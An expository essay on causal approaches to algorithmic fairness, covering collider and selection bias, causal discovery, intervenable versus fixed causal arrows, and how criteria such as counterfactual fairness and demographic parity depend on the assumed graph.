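Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias*, give an example of this for an audit. A company's model predicts salaries for three white and three Black workers with the same education. Two of the white workers and one of the Black workers live in suburb A, where every predicted salary is above $50,000, and the rest live in suburb B, where none is. Within each suburb race makes no difference, but overall two thirds of the white workers and one third of the Black workers get the higher figure. Xu and colleagues treat the suburb as an effect of both race and salary, so comparing neighbours hides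 the discrimination. (If the suburb affected salary instead, the same comparison would correctly show that race has no direct effect.)

The faithfulness assumption rules out exact cancellation. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, mention the usual defence that, for common families of distributions, only a vanishingly small share of possible effect sizes would cancel exactly. They also mention the reply that some effects exist to balance others, as in biological systems or policy decisions. The calculus scheme is an example, since its purpose would be to close the gap.

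Near-cancellation is also a problem, and faithfulness doesn't exclude it. If the scheme added 18 points instead of 20, a gap of 2 points would remain. In a file of 335 people, like the entrepreneurship programme's, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 5 points, even if the groups were the same size.

### What causal discovery returns

Data on more variables can narrow the possibilities. Causal discovery algorithms look for graphs whose conditional independences match those in the data. The PC algorithm, for example, starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes a line when it finds the pair independent given some of the other variables. It then works out the direction of as many of the remaining lines as it can. GES instead searches for the graph with the best statistical score.

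Usually several graphs match the data equally well. If S and A are associated but become independent given X, the graph could be S → X → A, S ← X ← A or S ← X → A. These three belong to one equivalence class because they imply the same conditional independences. The class excludes the collider S → X ← A, where S and A are independent until we adjust for X. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*, state Pearl's general rule that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have arrows between the same pairs of variables, in either direction, and contain the same colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them.

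An algorithm can output the whole class as one mixed graph, with an arrow where an edge has the same direction in every graph in the class and an undirected edge where the direction varies. An analyst can then use background knowledge, such as that a test came after an interview, to turn an undirected edge into an arrow, which sometimes determines the direction of other edges.

For the calculus data, PC would return only S — X. PC and GES assume that there is no hidden common cause and no selection, so they don't consider either explanation. If the analyst adds that taking calculus can't affect a person's race, the edge becomes S → X. Only the association comes from the data, and the arrow would be wrong if a common cause or selection produced that association. Some algorithms, such as FCI, allow for hidden common causes, but they leave more of the graph unresolved.

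The results on the Adult dataset illustrate the trade-off. Zanna and colleagues found that PC connected sex to salary directly and through variables such as marital status, type of employer and weekly hours. GES produced a sparser graph in which sex still affected salary but race had no path to it. FCI gave only one fully directed path from any of the four attributes they examined, and it started at marital status. Zanna and colleagues stress that a missing path in a learned graph is not evidence that race has no effect on salary.

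*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compares the graphs four algorithms produced from heart-failure data with a benchmark graph that connects 27 of 78 pairs of variables. The algorithms found between 6 and 10 of those connections, even when the scoring ignored direction. PC left 67 pairs unconnected, and the benchmark connects 20 of them. If the benchmark is right, about 30% of the pairs PC left unconnected should have had an edge.

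### Definite and possible descendants

An equivalence class may still determine whether S affects a particular covariate. A covariate is a definite descendant of S if S affects it in every graph in the class, a definite non-descendant if S affects it in none, and a possible descendant if S affects it in some graphs but not others.

Listing every graph quickly becomes impractical. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo and colleagues (2022) prove a criterion that uses only the mixed graph. To classify a covariate T, they consider every route from S to T that never goes against an arrowhead and has no shortcut, meaning that no edge joins two nodes that aren't consecutive on the route. The nodes immediately after S on these routes form what they call the critical set.

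- If the critical set is empty, T is a definite non-descendant.
- If it contains a node to which S already has an arrow, or two nodes with no edge between them, T is a definite descendant.
- Otherwise T is a possible descendant.

Suppose that for a person's religion S, neighbourhood N, school K and test score T, the algorithm returns S — N, S — K, N → T and K → T, with no edge between N and K. Religion may affect where people live, or where they grow up may affect their religion, and the same goes for schools.

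The routes from S to T are S — N → T and S — K → T, so the critical set is {N, K}. There is no edge between N and K, so T is a definite descendant. Listing the three graphs in the class confirms this. In the first, religion affects both neighbourhood and school. In the second, neighbourhood affects religion, which affects school. In the third, school affects religion, which affects neighbourhood. Religion affects the test score in all three.

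In the missing fourth graph, neighbourhood and school both affect religion (S). That would make S a collider, so neighbourhood and school would be independent until we adjusted for religion, and the data show the opposite. Li and colleagues give the rule that the undirected neighbours of S can all be its causes only if every pair of them is connected. Otherwise S must affect at least one of them.

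The critical set for neighbourhood contains only N. A single node can't form an unconnected pair, so N is a possible descendant, and so is K. The data therefore show that religion affects the score, but not whether it does so through neighbourhood, school or both.

Suppose the algorithm also returns the undirected edge N — K, and we know that the test came last. The critical set for T is still {N, K}, but now both can be causes of religion, so T becomes only a possible descendant. In the original graph, learning that neighbourhood affects religion would settle everything. N would be a definite non-descendant, and religion would have to affect school, because school could no longer be a cause of religion as well.

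Zuo and colleagues use the classification to choose inputs for a prediction model. If the equivalence class is correct, a model that uses only definite non-descendants gives the same prediction for a person and for her counterfactual self with another value of S. Those variables may provide little information, so they also tried adding the possible descendants. In simulations with ten-variable graphs and the correct equivalence class supplied, changing S moved the predictions by an average of 0.288 in a model with all variables, 0.023 in the model with possible descendants, and zero in the model with only definite non-descendants. When GES had to learn the class from the data, the last two figures rose to 0.084 and 0.079. Errors in the learned graph thus increased the effect of S on the predictions more than adding the possible descendants had.

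One response is to constrain a model's behaviour under all the remaining graphs at once, as Li and colleagues do. Another is to look for evidence outside the dataset.

### Evidence from outside the dataset

**Time order.** Dates can rule out one direction of an arrow. A calculus course at 17 can't affect a person's race at birth. But dates alone don't rule out a common cause, or selection if researchers assemble the data after both S and X took their values. Lee and Han (2022), in *A theory-based practical solution to correct for sex-differential participation bias*, make this point about large genetic databases such as the UK Biobank.

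Whether S could affect a covariate also depends on the date the covariate refers to. A family's income before a child's birth can't be an effect of that child's race, but the child's own income at 40 can be. If a column headed "household income" has no date, it could hold either kind of income. Family income before the birth may still be an effect of the parents' race. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* describes how discrimination in wages, housing and lending in the United States helps to pass disadvantage from one generation to the next.

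**Experiments.** The entrepreneurship programme could give its interviewers identical written answers under women's and men's names and compare the scores, as in the studies that put different names on CVs. A difference would establish an arrow from perceived sex to the interview score, but it would not show whether girls and boys grow up to give different answers. Finding no difference might only mean that the interviewers overlooked the names.

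**Measured common causes.** If the college records region, it can compare applicants from the same region. Under the common-cause mechanism, the gap disappears within each region, because two thirds of both groups took calculus in one region and one third in the other. The comparison requires accurate records. If the college has the wrong region for one applicant in ten, regardless of race, a gap of about 9 points that looks like an effect of race remains within each recorded region.

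The comparison also requires region to be a common cause. If families of one race have to leave the well-funded region after a child's birth because landlords there won't rent to them, region is partly an effect of race. Adjusting for it then causes post-treatment bias.

A census can help reveal selection. If it shows that calculus is equally common in both groups in the population, the gap among applicants must come from who applied. But many covariates, such as the programme's interview scores, don't exist for people outside the data.

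**Subject knowledge.** Biologists can exclude an arrow from sex to the genes on other chromosomes because they understand how conception works. Few social questions have such a firm answer. Zanna and colleagues note that a dataset may record people's education but not their unequal access to it, and that variables such as occupation or neighbourhood can reasonably take different places in the graph. People affected by a decision may also know of informal mechanisms that administrative data don't capture, and so can add an arrow that no algorithm would find. However, they and the experts may disagree about which arrows belong.

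### When an attribute has no causes

If we know from background knowledge that S is a root, a node with no arrows into it, then every undirected edge at S must point away from it. Zuo and colleagues prove that each covariate is then either a definite descendant of S or a definite non-descendant, so none is left as only a possible descendant.

Zuo and colleagues apply this to 395 pupils in a public dataset on mathematics grades, with sex as S. The learned graph gives sex four descendants: study time, going out with friends, weekday drinking, and weekend drinking. It classifies every other recorded variable as unaffected by sex. Leaving out sex and its four descendants raised the average prediction error only from 3.49 to 3.51 and reduced the measured unfairness from 0.76 to zero. The zero was guaranteed, however, because they generated the pupils' counterfactual records from the same learned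 graph. Any effect of sex that GES had missed in the 395 records would also be missing from the test.

If S is a root, no variable in the graph causes it, but S may still share an unrecorded cause with a covariate. Fawkes and colleagues use the stronger condition of ancestral closure, under which the sensitive attributes have no recorded causes and share no unrecorded ones with other variables. Kusner and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual fairness in 2017, required ancestral closure for a moral reason. If a person's race is treated as sensitive but her mother's race is not, a model could discriminate by the mother's race instead. They therefore add the causes of a sensitive attribute to the sensitive set.

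The assumption is reasonable for sex in a whole population. A child's sex is close to random, so boys and girls are born into families with similar incomes that live in similar places. Fawkes and colleagues compare this loosely to a large randomised trial.

Race is different because, in America and many other Western countries, a child's race at birth is correlated with the family's education, income and neighbourhood, all of which affect later test scores. Adding the parents' race to the graph doesn't help much, because it was correlated with the same things a generation earlier. If the analyst counts these circumstances as part of race, as in the "bundle of sticks" view, the correlation is no longer spurious, but it becomes unclear what a counterfactual change of race would leave unchanged. Religion can fail even the weaker root condition, since a person's place of origin affects it.

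### Selection into the data

Fawkes and colleagues' main argument applies even to sex. Most models in the causal fairness literature assume both ancestral closure and independent background factors. These two assumptions imply ignorability, which means that the covariates people would have with a given value of S have the same distribution in both groups. Ignorability holds in a randomised trial because a coin toss decides who gets the treatment.

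Their example is a dataset of American law students that Kusner and colleagues used, with college grades and scores on the law school admission test. For sex, ignorability would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all still have gone to college and taken the test, and their results would look like those of the women who did apply. That is hard to believe if some women are discouraged from a legal career, and it would be absurd for the 1950s.

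The problem arises even if ignorability holds in the whole population. Write D = 1 for people who enter the data. Sex affects who applies to law school, and so do grades. D is then a collider, and among applicants sex becomes associated with the grades they would have had as men or as women. Ignorability survives among them only if

P(D(s) = 1 | x, s) / P(D = 1 | s) = P(D(s′) = 1 | x, s) / P(D = 1 | s′)

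for every x, where D(s′) is whether the person would have entered the data with the other value of S. On the left is her chance of entering the data relative to the average for her own group. On the right is the chance she would have had with the other value of S, relative to that group's average. The two ratios are equal if people enter at random or everybody enters. Otherwise they are equal only by the kind of exact balance that faithfulness rules out.

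Under pure selection in the college example, changing a person's race would not change her calculus record. A model with an arrow from S to X and independent background factors fits the college's files perfectly, but it wrongly gives at least a fifth of group 0 a different counterfactual record. The male score that Bian and colleagues give Nancy would be wrong in the same way if women applicants averaged higher only because weaker women didn't apply.

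Fawkes and colleagues give a more troubling example, in which an applicant's disability halves the hours she can study. She is probably exceptional to have reached the application stage at all, and without the disability she might have been among the best candidates. Under the usual model, her counterfactual self is an average applicant without the disability, so a counterfactually fair decision under that model would treat her as average.

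Some datasets provably violate the condition. It implies that no woman's chance of inclusion, whatever her covariates, can exceed the ratio of women's overall inclusion rate to men's. In the Adult dataset this ratio is about 0.48. But the dataset includes everyone in the underlying census records who meets fixed rules, such as earning more than $100 a year and working at least some hours, so a woman who meets them has a chance of 1. For the condition to hold, she would have needed an impossible chance of about 2.1 as a man. Passing this check wouldn't show that the model is right, because the condition can fail even when no woman exceeds the limit.

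A decision rule can therefore satisfy counterfactual fairness under a fitted model without being fair to anyone's true counterfactual self. Fawkes and colleagues prove that any predictor that is counterfactually fair under a model of the usual kind satisfies demographic parity, meaning equal average treatment of the groups, on the data the model fits. They argue that if the model's counterfactuals are wrong, counterfactual fairness under that model guarantees only demographic parity. Methods that separate direct from indirect effects also rely on independent background factors, so the estimates in two well-known analyses of the Adult data are no longer guaranteed to measure those effects.

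The argument doesn't establish how large the errors are. If selection depends only weakly on sex or on the covariates, a model's counterfactuals may be close to the true ones. The dispute over the UK Biobank shows how hard it can be to measure selection bias. The argument also applies only to attributes people have from birth. It doesn't apply to a law school's perception of an applicant's sex, because that perception can't change the grades she already has.

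## Marking which arrows a decision-maker can change

An admissions office can change how it uses applicants' school records, but it can't change the schooling they have already had. It can know this without knowing whether sex affected that schooling. A ministry of education can change what schools teach, but it doesn't decide whom the office admits.

An arrow is intervenable for a decision-maker if they can replace the mechanism behind it in practice, and fixed otherwise. An analyst can mark the arrows on any graph in three steps.

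1. Name the actor and the date of the decision.
2. List the mechanisms, one structural equation for each node that has arrows into it.
3. Ask of each equation whether this actor could put another in its place, and mark all the arrows into that node accordingly.

In the training programme, the committee sets the rule that produces A, so it can change the arrows S → A and X → A. Any arrow from S to X is fixed because the applicants' records already exist. The three arrows into R are also fixed, since employers and the participants' home lives determine what happens after the course. As Bian and colleagues point out, the committee can therefore influence outcomes only indirectly.

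"The programme" may be too vague a name for an actor. Its own staff give the interview scores, so a director who acts before the interviews could hide applicants' names from the interviewers, but a committee that receives finished files could not. The same problem comes up in car insurance, one of Bian and colleagues' examples. Two customers may have the same risk label and pay the same premium, yet one may wait longer for claims to be settled because of more paperwork. The claims department or a regulator can change that, but the team that sets premiums can't.

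| Mechanism | Admissions office | School system | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sex and records affect admission (S → A, X → A) | Intervenable | Fixed | Partly, by banning the use of sex |
| How sex affects schooling (S → X, if it exists) | Fixed | Intervenable for future pupils | Partly, by inspecting schools |
| How sex affects work after the course (S → R) | Fixed | Fixed | Partly, by acting against employers who discriminate |
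| How earlier experience affects work (X → R) | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

A decision-maker can often change an arrow only partly. In *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) distinguish perfect interventions, which delete an arrow, from soft ones, which only weaken the relationship. They think perfect interventions are often impossible in social problems.

The date matters because past decisions become covariates in later ones. Rahmattalabi and Xiang describe how discrimination in stops, arrests and charges affects a person's criminal record, which raises the chance of later charges. A prosecutor's office can change how it charges people this year, but not the records created by its charges ten years ago.

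### Replacing one factor

A new admissions rule replaces only the factor π(a | s, x), the probability of decision a given sensitive attribute s and covariates x, so we can predict its results from past applicants' files. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, all with the same covariates.

| | Admitted | In work if admitted | In work if rejected | In work overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 50% | 40% | 46% |
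| Women | 40% | 40% | 20% | 28% |

If the committee admitted half of each group, 45% of the men and 30% of the women would be in work. The gap would shrink from 18 points to 15, and the remaining 15 come through the fixed arrow S → R.

An analyst can get the same figures by reweighting the old files, as Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023) do in *Pragmatic Fairness*. Each person's outcome counts in proportion to how much more or less likely the new rule makes the action that person received:

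average outcome under the new rule ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ · π_new(aᵢ | sᵢ, xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ, xᵢ)

An admitted woman counts 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times and a rejected one 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 times, which again gives 30%.

**A and R must have no hidden common cause.** Unrecorded charm would again make the prediction wrong. Suppose 40% of the women are charming, the committee admitted exactly those women, and the course does nothing for women. Charming women find work 40% of the time and the others 20% of the time, so the files match the table. Admitting half the women by lottery would then leave their employment rate at 28%, rather than raising it to the predicted 30%.

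Gultchin and colleagues state their conditions with an indicator that records which policy is in force. The indicator must be independent of S and X, and also independent of R given A, S and X. They consider this undemanding because they think it holds whenever S and X come before the choice of policy and A and R come after it. The charm example follows that order but still breaks the condition, because admission reveals that a woman is charming under the old policy but not under a lottery.

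**Overlap** requires that the old policy sometimes took each action the new one would take, for people with the same S and X. If the committee never admitted anyone from a low-ranked school, its files can't show how such people would do on the course. Gultchin and colleagues keep a new policy close to the range of actions in the data for each kind of person. In their experiments, they let it go beyond that range by the range's full width on either side, so some of the predictions rely on the fitted model rather than on observed outcomes.

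**Stable mechanisms.** The other two factors, p(s, x) and p(r | s, x, a), must stay the same after the change. If the programme announces that it favours founders, more applicants will register companies, which changes p(s, x). If it admits five times as many people, its graduates will compete with each other for the same jobs, which changes p(r | s, x, a).

One person's result may also depend on what happens to someone else, which statisticians call interference. Kusner, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact*, imagine two equally qualified neighbours of different races and one subsidy for moving to a better-connected area. If the neighbour from the majority group gets it, the two later earn $100,000 and $10,000, because the move lowers property prices on the old street. If the other neighbour gets it, the two earn $60,000 and $50,000. The total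 is $110,000 either way, but no formula that treats the two people separately could predict these incomes.

### Switching an arrow off on paper

An analyst can also remove an arrow in a calculation, whether or not anybody could remove it in practice. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, make this precise with edge interventions. An ordinary intervention on S gives it one value, and every arrow out of S carries that value. An edge intervention lets different arrows carry different values. For example, the arrow from S to A could carry "man" while the arrows from S to X and R carry "woman". The probability of each outcome r is then

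Σ over x and a of p(x | woman) · π(a | man, x) · p(r | woman, x, a)

In the example, this is the employment rate of women whom the committee treats as men: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 32%. If the arrow from S to R carries "man" instead, and the other two carry "woman", the rate is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 40% = 44%.

The two calculations have the same form, but the office could achieve only the 32%, by admitting women at the men's rate. No admission rule could achieve 44%, because even if the office admitted every woman, only 40% would find work.

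Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen recommend edge interventions only where we can at least imagine assigning the component of a treatment that acts along one arrow. If smoking affects heart disease only through nicotine, a nicotine-free cigarette removes that effect and leaves smoking's other effects in place. For the arrow from S to A, the component could be the name on the file. A component is harder to find for the arrow from S to R, which combines caregiving, transport and employers' prejudices.

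Edge interventions also need a stronger assumption than policy changes do. They combine the covariates a woman has as a woman with the treatment she would get as a man, which requires assuming that the background factors are independent. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen call this a "multiple worlds" model, and note that experiments can't in general test its assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person under both values of S. Predicting the average result of a new admissions rule doesn't require this assumption, and the office could check its prediction by trying the rule on a random half of next year's applicants.

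### Changeable and objectionable

Whether an arrow is unfair is a moral or legal question, and the answer doesn't follow from either kind of change. All four combinations occur in the training programme.

| | Objectionable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervenable for the office** | S → A: the committee demands higher scores from women | X → A: the committee prefers applicants who have founded a company |
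| **Fixed for the office** | S → R: employers turn away women who finish the course | X → R: former founders find startup jobs more easily |

An office that confuses the rows with the columns may excuse the employers' behaviour because it can't do anything about it, or may assume that a rule which removes S → A has dealt with all the unfairness in the graph.

The table is a simplification, because we usually object to whole paths rather than single arrows. Suppose teachers discouraged girls from founding companies. Then S → X → A carries an earlier injustice into the admission decision, even though a preference for founders looked acceptable on its own. The office can't change S → X, but it can cut this path by ignoring X. It can't cut S → X → R, because it can't change either arrow. In general, an actor can cut a path only if they can change at least one of its arrows, so the office can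 cut only paths that go through A.

Researchers who measure effects along particular paths mostly leave others to judge which paths are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give the example of a strength test on which men do better. A path from sex through the test to a hiring decision may be acceptable for a construction job but discriminatory for an accounting job. They also object to a path through the number of children an applicant has, because they think women shouldn't be penalised at work for having children. Kilbertus and colleagues offer two default positions. A sceptic objects to every path from S to the decision unless it passes through a variable marked as acceptable, while someone more lenient accepts every path unless it passes through a variable marked as a proxy, such as a name.

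*Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compares two causal models of the same decisions, one with a direct arrow from gender to the decision and one without. At one threshold, women's counterfactual chance of passing was 15 percentage points below men's in the model with the arrow and about 4 points above men's in the model without it. The paper treats preferring the model without the arrow as a normative judgement that doesn't follow from the measurements.

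According to *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026), path-specific fairness lets institutions decide which paths are admissible. An institution that would rather not change its own rule can therefore declare X → A acceptable. It seems better for somebody else to have a say, and Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser suggest asking policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public.

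### Planning for a fair world

Once someone has marked the unfair paths, one approach is to make decisions as if those paths didn't exist. Nabi and Shpitser look for a "fair world", the probability distribution p* closest to the real one, p, among those where the effects along unfair paths are zero or very small. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

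They tried this on the COMPAS records from Broward County, treating only the direct path from race to reoffending as unfair. In an ordinary prediction model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black along that path multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping this factor between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out altogether lowered it to 64.0%.

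Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, extend the idea from predictions to policies. Their example is a child-abuse hotline, where staff decide after each call whether to send a caseworker (A). S is the family's race. They divide the covariates into M, through which race may acceptably affect the decision because these features predict abuse, and X, the rest. They treat a direct effect of race on the decision as unfair, and also any effect of race on the outcome that doesn't pass through M. With a single decision, the agency then looks for the best policy under

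p(x) · p*(s | x) · p*(m | s, x) · π(a | s, x, m) · p(r | s, x, m, a)

Only the factors for S and M come from the fair world. The factor for R comes from the real world, because the agency doesn't control what happens to families after its decision. Nabi and colleagues state a theorem that the unfair effects are zero in this combined distribution, whatever policy the agency chooses and whatever mechanism produces the outcomes.

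That can't be true of every outcome mechanism. In the training example, women do worse than men whether or not they get a place. If this holds for every kind of applicant, the unfair effect under any rule that ignores sex is an average of negative numbers. Changing the mix of applicants changes the weights in that average but can't bring the average to zero. The guarantee therefore depends on finding fair-world models that meet the constraint, and sometimes there are none.

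Even where such models exist, calls to the hotline still come from the real world. Gultchin and colleagues object that Nabi and colleagues plan in a "projection" of the real process, with the unfair information already removed, and don't ask what the available actions can achieve. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue more broadly that comparing the world with an ideal one can lead to misguided interventions if it ignores how the injustice arose, who is responsible for what, and what a policy would do.

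Nabi and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. Their policy doesn't use a real caller's S and M, because those values come from the unfair world. It either averages over the values that S and M could take in the fair world or draws new values from that world. This loses information, including M, which they had classed as acceptable. A caseworker's visit might no longer depend on a parent's record of drug use. Nabi and Shpitser had already defended such losses as "unavoidable", because using all the information as effectively as possible is what discriminates. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) adds that there is no obvious principled way to know what values the "fair version" of a new person would have.

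In Nabi and colleagues' simulation, the fair policy reached an average outcome of 6.1, compared with 7.2 for an unrestricted policy and 4.8 for the policy that generated the data. They also applied the method to 5,278 COMPAS defendants, treating a high score as a decision to detain. The results depended on how much worse they assumed releasing someone who reoffends was than detaining someone. For most values of that assumption, the fair policy narrowed the racial gap in detention but didn't close it.

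Their reply works well as a defence of a rule that doesn't respond to unfair differences, but less well if the aim is to reduce them. In the training example, a place raises a woman's chance of work by 20 points and a man's by 10. A rule that averages over sex assigns everyone a gain of 15 points, which gives no reason to favour women. An office that wanted to narrow the employment gap would give women priority, but that uses the direct arrow from S to A, which Nabi and colleagues rule out. So the dispute is partly about whether a decision should ignore an injustice elsewhere in the graph or try to make up for it.

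### Acting on proxies and on circumstances

Kilbertus and colleagues stay closer to what people can change. They separate the sensitive attribute from its proxies, such as names, visual features or the language spoken at home, because it is sometimes possible to intervene on a proxy. A decision rule shows no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to any value leaves the distribution of decisions the same:

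P(decision | do(P = p)) = P(decision | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

Deleting names from the committee's files is enough only if the names haven't already affected something else in them. Suppose the interviewers knew the names, and a female name (P = 1) lowered an applicant's interview score. In a linear version of Kilbertus and colleagues' example,

X = α·S + β·P + N
committee's score = λ_P·P + λ_X·X

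where N is everything else that affects the interview. Setting P = p and substituting the equation for X gives

committee's score = (λ_P + λ_X·β)·p + λ_X·(α·S + N)

The name has no effect if λ_P = −λ_X·β. If a female name lowers the interview score by 4 points, β is −4, and a committee that gives the interview a weight of 1 should add 4 points for applicants with female names. The committee can't change the interviewers' past behaviour (P → X), so it cancels the effect through an arrow it can change, P → A. A committee that ignored names would leave the 4-point penalty in place.

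The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of β. If women scored 4 points lower for reasons unrelated to their names, adding 4 points would create an effect of the name instead of removing one. This criterion also allows sex to affect the decision through α, for example through schooling. A director who hides names from next year's interviewers does not need to estimate β.

Kusner and colleagues focus more on the effects of decisions. They define an impact as a real-world event, such as whether a student graduates, that controllable decisions and uncontrollable factors jointly cause. An actor can't rewrite the equation for R, but can choose the actions that go into it.

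In their main example, the US Department of Education wants more pupils at 345 New York City high schools to take college entrance exams, and it can pay for a calculus teacher at 25 of the schools. An applicant's calculus record is a covariate that a college can't change, but the department can act on whether a school offers calculus. S is the racial make-up of a school, and the model allows for interference, since pupils can take classes at nearby schools.

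When Kusner and colleagues simply maximised the predicted share of pupils taking the exams, all but two of the courses went to majority-white schools. They then added a limit on what they call counterfactual privilege:

E[R(s, z) | s, x] − E[R(s′, z) | s, x] < τ

Here z is the full list of which schools get a teacher, and s′ is an alternative make-up in which a school's pupils are all Black, all Hispanic or all white. No school's predicted exam rate may exceed its rate under s′ by τ or more. With a small τ, majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools received courses, and as τ rose, more went to majority-white schools. The limit is one-sided so that a plan doesn't count as unfair just because a school would have done better with a different racial make-up.

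Kusner and colleagues calculate the limit using only covariates that S doesn't affect, so that they don't have to model how race affects a school's other characteristics. The department therefore can't ignore the arrow from S to X, even though it is choosing which schools get a teacher and not trying to change that arrow. Its forecast also needs the same conditions as any other forecast from old data. For example, the dataset doesn't record how ambitious parents are. If schools that already teach calculus have more ambitious parents, a new teacher elsewhere would raise exam-taking by less than the model predicts.

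## Which fairness claims depend on the arrow from attribute to covariates

A college that only wants to treat applicants with equal scores equally doesn't need to know whether S affects X, because it can compare the groups' admission rates at each score without asking why one group scores higher. The Department of Education does need to know, because it limits counterfactual privilege.

### The criteria in symbols

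Write π(s, x) for the chance that a person with attribute s and covariates x gets the favourable action, such as a college place. Conditional parity requires the same chance for people with the same covariates:

π(0, x) = π(1, x) for every x

A rule that ignores S meets this automatically. Bian and colleagues call the criterion "equal opportunity", which is confusing because Hardt and colleagues had already given that name to something else in 2016. As Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) state it in *Counterfactual Fairness*, Hardt's criterion is

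P(R̂ = 1 | S = 0, R = 1) = P(R̂ = 1 | S = 1, R = 1)

where R̂ is a prediction of the outcome R. Among students who will in fact graduate, for example, equal shares of each group must get a favourable prediction. A single cut-off score gives conditional parity, but it fails Hardt's criterion if 80% of the future graduates in one group score above it and only 60% of those in the other. Chengchun Shi, one of Bian's co-authors, also worked on *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which uses the name in Hardt's sense.

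Demographic parity compares whole groups, whatever their covariates:

P(A = 1 | S = 0) = P(A = 1 | S = 1)

Counterfactual fairness compares a person with their counterfactual self:

π(s, x) = π(s′, x′)

Here x′ stands for the covariates the same person would have had with attribute s′. If several values of x′ are consistent with the person's record, the right-hand side is an average over them.

Natural direct and indirect effects separate the two ways in which a change of S can alter a decision. Let A(s, X(s′)) be the decision about a person whom the committee treats as having attribute s, but whose covariates are those they would have had with s′. For the members of group 1, the two effects are

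direct: E[A(0, X(1)) − A(1, X(1)) | S = 1]
indirect: E[A(0, X(0)) − A(0, X(1)) | S = 1]

The first changes only the attribute that the committee sees. The second then changes the covariates to match. "Natural" means that the covariates take the values they would have taken by themselves, not values that the analyst picks. Any difference between the groups that would remain if everybody had S = 0 is spurious:

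spurious: E[A(0, X(0)) | S = 0] − E[A(0, X(0)) | S = 1]

The three parts add up to the whole gap, P(A = 1 | S = 0) − P(A = 1 | S = 1).

Plečko and Bareinboim connect this kind of breakdown to US and EU anti-discrimination law. Disparate treatment, which means using the attribute in the decision, corresponds to a direct effect. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one group, but the law may excuse the practice if the business needs it.

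Interventional fairness, which Salimi and colleagues proposed in 2019, allows for such excuses. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, define it as

P(A = 1 | do(S = 0), do(X_ad = x_ad)) = P(A = 1 | do(S = 1), do(X_ad = x_ad)) for every x_ad

where X_ad stands for the admissible covariates, those through which S may acceptably affect the decision, such as strength in hiring for construction work. Any rule that uses only admissible covariates and covariates that S doesn't affect meets the criterion.

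| Claim | Does its truth depend on S → X? | What it becomes without the arrow | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional parity | No | The same claim | Unequal treatment at some x that occurs in both groups |
| Demographic parity | No | The same claim | Unequal group averages |
| Counterfactual fairness | Yes | Conditional parity | Unequal treatment of x and x′, given a model of x′ |
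| No natural direct effect | No, if the average is over one group | The same claim | Differences at equal x that don't average to zero, if A shares no hidden cause with S or X |
| No natural indirect effect | Yes | True automatically | An effect of S on A through X, if there are no hidden common causes |
| Interventional fairness | Only through covariates that aren't admissible | Differences at equal x average to zero for each x_ad | A remaining effect of S, if there are no hidden common causes |

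Without the arrow S → X, the counterfactual covariates x′ are the same as x, so counterfactual fairness becomes conditional parity. With the arrow, data can refute counterfactual fairness without a full model of x′ if S → X is the only link between S and X. Counterfactual fairness then implies demographic parity, so unequal group averages rule it out, though equal averages don't confirm it.

Zuo and colleagues describe interventional fairness as testable with observational data, but they too assume there are no hidden common causes or selection bias.

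### One gap under two graphs

Suppose a college uses a test score x as its only covariate and admits each applicant with a chance of x/100. The average score is 60 in group 0 and 54 in group 1. (All scores are far enough from 0 and 100 for the sums below to work.)

The college ignores S, so conditional parity holds. Demographic parity fails because the college admits 60% of group 0 and 54% of group 1. Both results depend only on the rule and the scores, so changing the graph does not affect them.

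Whether the rule is counterfactually fair to an applicant in group 1 with a score of 50 depends on what causes the score gap between the groups. If belonging to group 1 lowers everybody's score by 6 points, she would have scored 56 in group 0, and her chance would have been 56% rather than 50%. The rule is then unfair to her by 6 percentage points. If a common cause such as region produces the whole gap, she would have scored 50 in either group, and the rule is counterfactually fair. It is also counterfactually fair to her if the gap comes only from who applied.

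Now suppose the college adds 6 points to the score of everyone in group 1 before it calculates their chance. Both groups then have an average chance of 60%, so demographic parity holds, but conditional parity fails by 6 points. The applicant with a score of 50 has a chance of 56%. If S causes the gap, her counterfactual self also has a chance of 56%, and the rule is counterfactually fair. If a common cause produces the gap, her counterfactual self has a score of 50 and no bonus, so the college favours her by 6 points because of her group.

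| | No bonus, S causes the gap | No bonus, common cause | Bonus, S causes the gap | Bonus, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional parity | Holds | Holds | Fails by 6 | Fails by 6 |
| Demographic parity | Fails by 6 | Fails by 6 | Holds | Holds |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fails by 6 | Holds | Holds | Fails by 6 |
| Interventional fairness, score admissible | Holds | Holds | Fails by 6 | Fails by 6 |
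| Interventional fairness, nothing admissible | Fails by 6 | Holds | Holds | Fails by 6 |
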